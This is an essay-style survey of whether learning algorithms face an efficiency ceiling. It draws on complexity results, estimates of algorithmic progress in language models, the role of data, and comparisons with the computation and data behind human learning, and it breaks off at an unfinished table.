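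Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights that make a network with two hidden units fit a set of examples is NP-hard, even if such weights exist. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method always succeeds. The theorem applies when the network must be exactly that size. With as many hidden units as examples, a computer can usually find a perfect fit by solving linear equations, although the network may do badly on new cases.

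These theorems have not stopped practical training, for several reasons. Most text, unlike a cryptographic code, is not designed to be unlearnable. Failing to predict encrypted strings barely raises a language model's loss, because they make up a tiny share of its training text. Developers also use large networks and accept imperfect predictions. Partial progress usually helps on ordinary tasks. A model that has learned spelling but not grammar has a lower loss than one that has learned neither, while a parity learner gains nothing from nine correct bits.

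Training data can also include intermediate results. Suppose each parity example shows the running parity after each of the ten relevant bits. Each step then adds one unknown bit to a known parity, so the learner needs to test at most 100 candidates per step, or 1,000 in all, instead of 1.7 × 10¹³ combinations of ten bits. Barak and colleagues leave open how often real tasks require searches like parity without intermediate results to guide them.

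A learner also may not need to predict everything about its data. Voitovych and colleagues' algorithm can learn to predict the labels of cases even when cryptography makes the cases unpredictable, because the labels follow a rule from a simple known class.

The known hardness results barely constrain the minimum computation needed to learn ordinary text. No known theorem rules out a method that reaches Chinchilla's loss with a few operations per token instead of 420 billion, though no known argument shows that such a method exists.

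### The cost of running a model

Running a trained model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes per token, plus the computation for attention. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of other tokens to get scores, applies the exponential function to them, and uses the results as weights to average the values. With n tokens there are about n² scores, so a million tokens require about a trillion scores each time the model performs this step.

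In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song studied how quickly an algorithm can approximate attention with a very small error when each query and key has about log n entries. If the largest entry grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can do this in nearly linear time, meaning n multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. If the entries can reach the order of √(log n), SETH implies that no algorithm can do it in n¹·⁹ steps, or in n raised to any other fixed power below 2.

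The faster method replaces the exponential function with a polynomial. In the simplest case, each weight is 1 plus the score. The weighted sum of the values is then the sum of all the values, plus the query multiplied by a sum of products of keys and values. Neither sum depends on the query, so a computer can calculate both once and reuse them for every token. More accurate polynomials need more of these sums, but the number stays manageable if the scores are small. Once scores can reach the order of log n, one token's weight can exceed all the others combined. Attention can then find the closest match among n items, which takes nearly n² steps if SETH is true.

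This lower bound assumes SETH, which is false if the refutations of October 2026 hold, though they do not provide a faster algorithm for attention. Even under SETH, the bound applied only to worst-case inputs and only to designs that calculate attention in this form. A model could combine tokens another way, provided it still performed well enough.

### One pass or many steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing a token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if a transformer computes with numbers of about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, a single pass can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. The gates in these circuits can test whether more than a given number of their inputs are 1.

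Suppose someone swaps pairs among five cups many times, and the model has to give the final order. The cups have only 120 possible orders, but most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that circuits of this kind cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. A model can avoid the problem by writing down the order after each swap, because it uses what it has written to produce the next token. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomially many intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

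Intermediate steps therefore lift the limit but require more computation, since following 1,000 swaps this way takes at least 1,000 extra tokens. These theorems concern what a transformer can compute with the right parameters, which training may fail to find. For example, fixed-depth circuits with these gates easily compute parity, but gradient descent struggles to learn it.

### What a bounded learner can extract

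Limited computation also affects which patterns in data a learner can use. Finzi and colleagues define a measure that depends on it. For a given time limit, consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Choose the one that minimises

length of the program in bits + expected loss on the data in bits.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner can extract. The program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

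Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low, because a short program containing the seed reproduces them. But if the generator is secure, no polynomial-time learner can predict them noticeably better than chance, so they have almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Some of the irreducible loss in a scaling law might likewise come from patterns that are predictable in principle but not by any fast program.

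Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps under three rules that are equally short to write down. The models quickly learned a simple pattern for rule 15, improved slowly on rule 54 as training continued, and made no progress on rule 30. In another experiment with rule 30, the researchers hid some of the starting cells, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

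They also compared two transformers on rule 54. One predicted the final row directly, while the other could write out the intermediate rows first. With a small computing budget, the direct model did better and learned an increasingly complicated set of patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it with a much shorter description, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect this shift to a shorter description to be unusual in natural data, where more computation normally reveals more structure.

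The measure helps explain how AlphaZero could learn so much from the rules of chess. By playing against itself, a learner with limited computation can find patterns that it lacks the computation to derive directly from the rules. A learner with unlimited computation could derive everything from the rules, so the games would add nothing.

Epiplexity does not yet provide a ceiling on learning. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming one-way functions exist, that for n bits of some kinds of data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40, whereas large models store many gigabytes. Nobody can search all programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, is often several times larger than their more rigorous one. Both depend on today's training methods, and a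 better method could find a shorter program or a lower loss.

The estimates have been more useful for comparing datasets. In tests by Finzi and colleagues, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images, and the models found no structure in over 99 per cent of the information in the images. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes estimates that need less computation for choosing and generating training data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the original estimation methods do not provide a low-computation signal for each training batch.

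### Do such theorems limit language models?

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to argue that language models of any size will inevitably make errors. Their first theorem covers any list of models that a program can generate. Its proof uses the diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem to construct a function that every model on the list gets wrong for at least one input.

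As in the time hierarchy theorem, the hard function is artificial. A program can compute f, so the list cannot contain every program that always gives an answer. For a list of all polynomial-time models, the theorem shows only that some slower program can compute a function that none of them can.

According to a second theorem, each model fails on infinitely many inputs. The printed proof assigns input k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model again fails only once. Assigning infinitely many inputs to each model would repair the proof, but f would still be artificial.

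Their theorem about the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is correct. Any program that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many cases. But the theorem applies to every algorithm, so it cannot show that language models are far from the best one. It also doesn't mean that a model must make false claims, because a model can answer "I don't know". In practice, programmers can often prove that a particular program stops.

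Mohsin and colleagues also point out that a model of limited size cannot store unlimited unrelated facts, and that a learner cannot infer one such fact from the others. Both points are correct, and they limit what a model can memorise, but a model that can search a database does not have to memorise those facts.

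## How fast have learning algorithms improved, and is there a sign of a ceiling?

No known theorem establishes how much computation a learner needs, so the next step is to look for signs of a ceiling in past progress. Improvement should slow as algorithms approach a limit.

### Matching an older result with less computation

Most measurements of progress compare the computation that older and newer methods need for the same result, as in OpenAI's AlexNet example. The 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019 means that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* splits the gain into fewer passes through the data and less computation per pass. EfficientNet, the best design of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much computation for each. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than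 AlexNet but 2.6 times as much computation for each.

Small choices in training affected these figures. When OpenAI's researchers reduced the size of the training steps gradually instead of in sudden drops, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, though final accuracy barely changed. They also found faster progress in translation and in the games Go and Dota. On one translation task, a 2017 transformer used 61 times less computation to match the performance of a 2014 design.

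For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text collections. They adapted the Chinchilla formula to let methods improve over time:

loss = A/(N × gᵗ)^α + B/(D × hᵗ)^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. The factors g and h are the yearly gains in how well methods use parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods multiply effective compute by g × h a year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year.

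Extrapolating this rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, while physical computation grew about a millionfold. But Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead of loss, combining 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. To convert capability into computation, it uses three Llama model families, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average, multiplying training computation by e (about 2.72) raised capability by 0.168 points. The most capable models also gained 0.297 points a year that additional computation did not explain. Getting the same gain from computation alone would have required multiplying training computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate falls to 4 with only the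 Llama 2 family and rises to 20 with only Llama 3.1. The full range of estimates is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers reduce the training computation needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. It fits a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that used training computation most efficiently, and finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold a year is too low for this kind of progress.

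| Source | What newer models had to match | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | about 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | about 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Existing abilities, post-training included | 16 to 60 |

### Why the estimates disagree

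Part of the difference comes from what counts as progress. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. This post-training greatly improves benchmark scores, but Ho and colleagues left it out. Post-training also led to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One 2025 estimate is that this change was worth about as much as using ten times the pretraining computation. But reasoning models also use much more computation for each answer, which is not included in estimates based on training computation alone.

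Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can distil an existing model. Newer models are more likely to have seen test questions in training or to have been trained specifically for popular benchmarks, so their scores can exaggerate their general ability.

All the language model estimates are uncertain because later models have mostly used both more computation and better methods, which makes it hard to tell which caused an improvement. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Other researchers fit trend lines to a handful of models, which has produced estimates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

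Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the benchmark scale, now guesses that algorithmic efficiency grows about tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He also compares GPT-3 from 2020 with gpt-oss-20b from 2025, two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of computation. gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

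### Taking the gains apart

If algorithms became ten times more efficient every year, their efficiency would grow a millionfold in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, but Epoch AI notes that their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the efficiency gains.

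The researchers began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a small transformer and measure how much more or less computation it needs to reach the same loss. They tested the main components that had changed since 2017, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the way a model represents word order. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

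The missing gains might appear only at larger scales. Ho and colleagues could not tell from their data whether this was so, because versions of their formula in which the exponents improve over time fitted nearly as well. Gundlach's group therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, the transformer's loss fell as C^(−0.093), where C is training computation, and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067).

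The small difference between these exponents has a large effect. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's efficiency advantage by about 18. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those improvements gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

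The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistaken rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional computation for larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data only as C^0.27, where C is training computation. They derived this rule from small models and left some parameters out of the count. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. If the Chinchilla formula is right, the old rule required about 1.2 times as much computation as the new one for the same performance at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, Gundlach's equation gives a factor of about 130. It is unclear how many developers followed the old rule.

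In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, extrapolated to a typical 2023 training budget, with close to 90 per cent of it from scale-dependent changes. Their revised paper reduces the total to 3,360, the product of 352 for the switch to transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else. Because gains multiply, the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, on which the first two changes make up 88 per cent of the revised total.

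The total is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with both curves fixed to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the largest scale in the extrapolation. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. Tuning made a large difference for SGD, a simple optimiser that researchers long considered unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the performance gap. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more certain than the total, because it held whenever the group varied the exponents.

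The paper covers inventions up to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning and newer optimisers. It can't explain the rapid progress on benchmarks since then.

### A different gap at every scale

Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one grows as C^0.2, where C is the computation used in training. Between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁶ FLOP, C increases by a factor of 10¹⁰, so the advantage increases by a factor of (10¹⁰)^0.2, or 100. A method that is twice as efficient in a small experiment at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be 200 times as efficient in a large training run at 10²⁶ FLOP.

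The distance to a ceiling therefore depends on how much computation is used. Today's methods could be nearly optimal at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a thousandfold short of optimal at 10²⁶. The best method for large runs might do worse than current ones in small experiments, in which case researchers would probably discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate.

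Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all have the same design, with training budgets that grow about fourfold a year, as those of notable models have. The series appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no yearly progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

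Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to separate the two effects. With growing compute budgets, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP it rose only 155-fold, and nearly all of that came from the transformer, so eight years of work on the transformer itself produced little at this scale. Small transformers may be close to the lowest loss achievable with so little computation, or researchers may have chosen improvements for their value in much larger models.

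The scale-dependent share may be even larger than Gundlach's group estimated, because they treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as twofold at every scale. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with computation.

### How much of the progress is better data?

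Better training text can also let a model reach the same result with less computation. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the newer Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, programming and quiz questions. He thinks Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. Benchmarks don't test for that information, so the change in data looks like pure progress. Epoch AI finds this argument plausible and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data. But it isn't sure that data explains all the progress, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

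Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of newer data and newer training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public text collection. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

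Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is only slightly more than the gain from data alone and much less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two separate gains multiplied (12 × 3.7). The yearly rate is also far below the threefold reported by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han suggest that many gains appear only at larger scales or with longer texts. They also point out that much research on model design made very large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or saving memory. An experiment with small models does not measure that benefit.

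Gundlach's figure for the gain from better data, at most threefold, is lower than Patel and Han's. Gundlach's group ran no experiments on data and took the figure from a 2024 study, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. The tenfold gain claimed in that study for its own new collection is close to Patel and Han's result.

If most of the progress came from data, the ceiling depends partly on how much further data selection can improve. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selection from a fixed archive can't keep improving forever. Selection may also help large models less, because they can train on weaker text without much harm, while a small model has to use its limited capacity on the most useful text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough computation it is best not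 to filter at all. The advantage of filtered data would then shrink with scale, while the transformer's advantage grows. New synthetic data could extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it.

Comparisons of total cost combine all these sources of improvement. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that his program nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks for about $73 of computing time, compared with about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. The 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware, better training text, a better model design and faster code, and the total alone does not show how much further each could improve.

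### Faster code

A program can run the same training faster without any change to the method or the data. Anthropic gives its models the task of speeding up code that trains a language model. It reports that the speed-up they achieved rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold within about a year.

This is evidence that AI systems can make code run much faster by improving its implementation, but Anthropic both designed the task and reported the results. The 52-fold speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was. Specialists have spent years working on a laboratory's production code, so the same models would probably find much less to improve there.

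Implementation is the one area with an obvious ceiling, because hardware limits how many operations a processor can perform per second. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that maximum, better code for the same operations can speed it up by a factor of at most 2.5. Larger gains require fewer operations or faster ones, such as arithmetic on less precise numbers.

### Would a slowdown be visible?

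None of these records shows a clear slowdown. Ho and colleagues split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimated the rate of progress before and after each split. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, though usually only slightly, and they warn that the test could easily miss a moderate change. In the AlexNet series, efficiency rose 4.3-fold in the first two years and about tenfold in the next five, a somewhat lower yearly rate, but the series has only six record-setting models, too few to establish a trend.

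More recent data suggest an acceleration. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Reasoning models probably contributed to the faster progress, but they appeared only several months after that date. The scores reflect larger training budgets as well as changes in methods. The test for acceleration is also unreliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

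A smooth trend would not rule out a nearby ceiling. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year at first, and this growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the maximum efficiency already reached. When methods reach 10 per cent of the maximum, they still improve 2.7-fold a year. Nobody could distinguish that from threefold growth with current data, because Ho's confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3. Two years later, methods reach 50 per cent of the maximum. They then improve 1.7-fold a year, which is barely outside the interval, and their efficiency can only double once more.

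A slowdown would not prove that the ceiling is close either. Suppose instead that the growth rate falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude of improvement that remain, starting from six. The rate then reaches the same 1.7-fold a year when three orders of magnitude are left, so methods could still become a thousand times as efficient. We can't infer the height of a ceiling from a slowdown without knowing how progress slows near a ceiling, and no theory of learning predicts that.

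Growing effort can also hide that improvements are becoming harder to find. Computer chip density kept doubling about every two years, but according to a 2017 study quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, each doubling by then took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Efficiency on the AlexNet task improved steadily while private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion between 2012 and 2018. With constant funding, efficiency might have levelled off.

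When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can keep rising even after algorithms stop improving. If nobody improved on today's transformer but training budgets kept growing fourfold a year, its measured advantage over LSTMs would still grow by about 63 per cent a year, by Gundlach's extrapolation.

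## What does the human brain show about efficient learning?

The human brain shows that a certain level of learning efficiency is possible, though past progress does not show how far learning algorithms are from their limit. People learn to reason, plan and do research within a few decades, using an organ that runs on about 20 watts. If a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does, the best possible learning algorithm needs no more computation or data than a brain. How much this suggests today's AI systems could improve depends on how much computation a brain performs and on whether brains and AI systems are comparable.

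### The computation in a human lifetime

The usual estimate of the computation behind everything a person learns is 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which is assumed to be enough to do a brain's work, multiplied by 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years. Most of the uncertainty is in the 10¹⁵ figure, which comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts.

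The brain can provide an upper bound on the computation that intelligence requires, but not a lower bound. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

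Carlsmith gives most weight to a calculation based on the signals between brain cells:

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections, called synapses.
2. Each neuron sends a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to work out how one signal affects the receiving neuron. Allowing up to 100 FLOP for complications gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

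This range is based on the assumption that learning and slower kinds of signalling between cells would not add much. Most experts with a view on the slower signals agreed, but neuroscientists still cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

Other methods give a rough check. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ a second at the ten images a second that people can recognise. Carlsmith guesses that this task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain, and that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much computation as the classifier uses. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Similar calculations from models of the retina give 10¹² to 10²⁰. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which would limit an ideal conventional computer running on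 20 watts to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP a second. This limit may not hold for brains, because they may not erase bits as chips do.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at less than 10 per cent. The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There appears to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, which may have used more. The comparison depends heavily on which figure for the brain is right:

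| Brain, FLOP per second | Brain, FLOP in 30 years | Largest training estimate, relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times less |

If the last row were correct, AI training would already use less computation than a human lifetime, so the brain would not be evidence that training could be more efficient.

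Forecasters sometimes give larger gaps because they compare the brain with hypothetical training runs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI that could fully automate AI research. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6, on the basis that training computation grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

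### The words a person hears and reads

The difference in data is larger. Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. By that estimate, a 13-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. Someone who then reads for two hours a day over 20 years, at 250 words a minute, adds about 220 million. Chinchilla still trained on thousands of times as much text. The best methods that Kim and colleagues tested on a fixed amount of text cut the data needed about fivefold, which closes little of this gap.

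BabyLM measures what a model can learn from 100 million words, or from 10 million in a smaller track. Competitors may go through their text at most ten times. One test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For the 2026 round, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives a top English score of 80.75 per cent at the time of writing.

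Current models trained on about as many words as a child encounters learn a good deal of grammar but little of what a child knows and can do. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported that the highest score so far in the 2026 100-million-word track was 59.54 per cent on EWoK, a test of common sense on which guessing also scores about 50 per cent. In 2025 the models also fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Charpentier and colleagues found that the models could not reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Their paper cites earlier research in which the mechanism behind this ability developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

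No 2025 entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained under the new limits. Using more computation did not reliably improve results. This could indicate a plateau, but the track had only seven models from four participants.

The competition may also overstate how efficiently the models learn. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that a child hears each sentence once, whereas most of the models they reviewed read their text three to ten times. The organisers had argued that people can return to past experiences in memory, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for equating this with rereading. The models' text also differs from what children hear. Speech addressed to children made up about 10 per cent of what the 2024 winner read, and one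 of the 2025 winners read none. More realistic text has had mixed effects on grammar scores, and arranging the text by hand from simple to complex has not brought consistent gains.

### Is the comparison fair?

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the newborn's brain. But *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a maximum of about 10⁹ bits for the information the genome can pass on, which is far too little to set 10¹⁴ synapses individually. At the compression rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, the 100 million words of English a child hears contain about 4 × 10⁸ bits, and Chinchilla's training text contains almost 4 × 10¹² bits. The genome could therefore hold more information than all the words a child hears, but nearly 4,000 times less than Chinchilla's training text. Counting the genome as additional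 text for the child would narrow the gap in data only three- or fourfold.

A bit of the genome may be much more useful for learning than a bit of text, because natural selection kept what worked. Finding a short program can also take vastly more computation than running it, as with Levin search. The brain is therefore evidence that an efficient learning program of moderate length exists, but not that researchers can find it with little computation. The difficulty of the search affects the chance of reaching the limit on algorithmic efficiency, but not the limit itself.

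*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on why brains and neural networks learn so differently, argues that evolution probably did not give people a special learning algorithm. Human brains look like enlarged versions of other primates' brains, and geneticists have not found major mutations that would explain the difference in ability.

People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions. By one common estimate, the senses deliver around 10⁷ bits a second. Over 30 years that is about 10¹⁶ bits, thousands of times more than Chinchilla's training text. But most of it is redundant. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour, for example, sees almost the same scene throughout. The essay notes that blind and deaf people often have normal reasoning ability, even when they do worse on language tasks, which would be surprising if the quantity of sensory data were decisive.

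Images have not helped BabyLM models so far. No entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024, nor did the only entry in 2025. This is weak evidence, because the format the organisers supplied the images in may have held the models back.

Choosing what to learn could matter more than the amount of data, as it did for the learner that searched for a threshold. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* questions whether children choose that well, since they often watch the same video hundreds of times and explore new games almost at random. These are casual observations, and repetition may teach children something adults don't notice.

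If sight and action explain why people need so few words, then counting words overstates how efficiently people use data. The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP would not change, because it covers everything the brain does, including vision and movement.

Models also know far more facts than any person. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much computation as 500 human lifetimes, if the middle estimate for the brain is right. A model that learned as much from that run as 500 specialists in different fields would have learned as much per FLOP as they did. But each specialist had to learn to speak, read and reason, so a single efficient learner should need much less than 500 lifetimes of computation to cover all their fields. The breadth of models' knowledge therefore explains some of the 500-fold gap, but nobody knows how much.

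Previous experience also makes people look efficient. An adult who learns a card game in ten minutes already knows what cards, turns and rules are. The essay lists comparisons in which neural networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. In one experiment, language models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. A trained model, like an adult, can build on earlier learning, so people and models may differ mostly in how much data they need before they can learn this quickly.

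Another objection is that brains do not perform floating-point operations. Carlsmith agrees that the "FLOP equivalent" of a brain has no single clear meaning, so he asks only how many FLOP would be enough. His figures also assume a computer with ample memory and no delay in moving data. Real chips have to fetch their data, while a brain stores data where it uses them. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse, and had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. A program that copied the brain's method might therefore run slowly on today's chips even if it needed few operations, so the effective limit on efficiency for that hardware could be lower than the brain suggests.

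### Does the brain see too little data for its size?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* argues that algorithms could become far more efficient than the brain, partly because the brain learns inefficiently. A common rule drawn from the Chinchilla study is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter and each second of life as a data point, an adult has about 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points. Under that rule, a brain this size would need 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, or more than 60 million years of experience.

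If the rule applied, a much smaller brain with much more experience could perform as well using less computation. Tamay Besiroglu calculated from the Chinchilla formula that the saving would be about 30,000-fold, or 4.5 orders of magnitude. A plausible biological reason for such an imbalance between brain size and experience is that evolution could enlarge the brain, but no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

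With the formula's rounded 2022 constants, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points has a reducible loss of about 1.25, nearly all of it due to limited data.
2. The cheapest model with the same loss has about 250 million parameters and trains on about 8 billion tokens.
3. Parameters times data points falls from 10²³ to about 2 × 10¹⁸, a saving of about 47,000-fold. Epoch AI's constants give almost the same result.

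The second step shows that the formula does not describe brains. Training such a model takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, little more than Patel and Han used for their largest experiments on fairly easy benchmarks. A model of this size falls far short of an adult's abilities, so the brain must get far more out of its data than the formula allows. The formula might still have the right shape for brains with different constants, but the saving would then depend on those constants, which nobody has measured.

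The result also depends on what counts as a data point. A second of sight, sound and movement could correspond to many tokens, and repeating the calculation with other values changes the saving enormously:

| Tokens per second of experience | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
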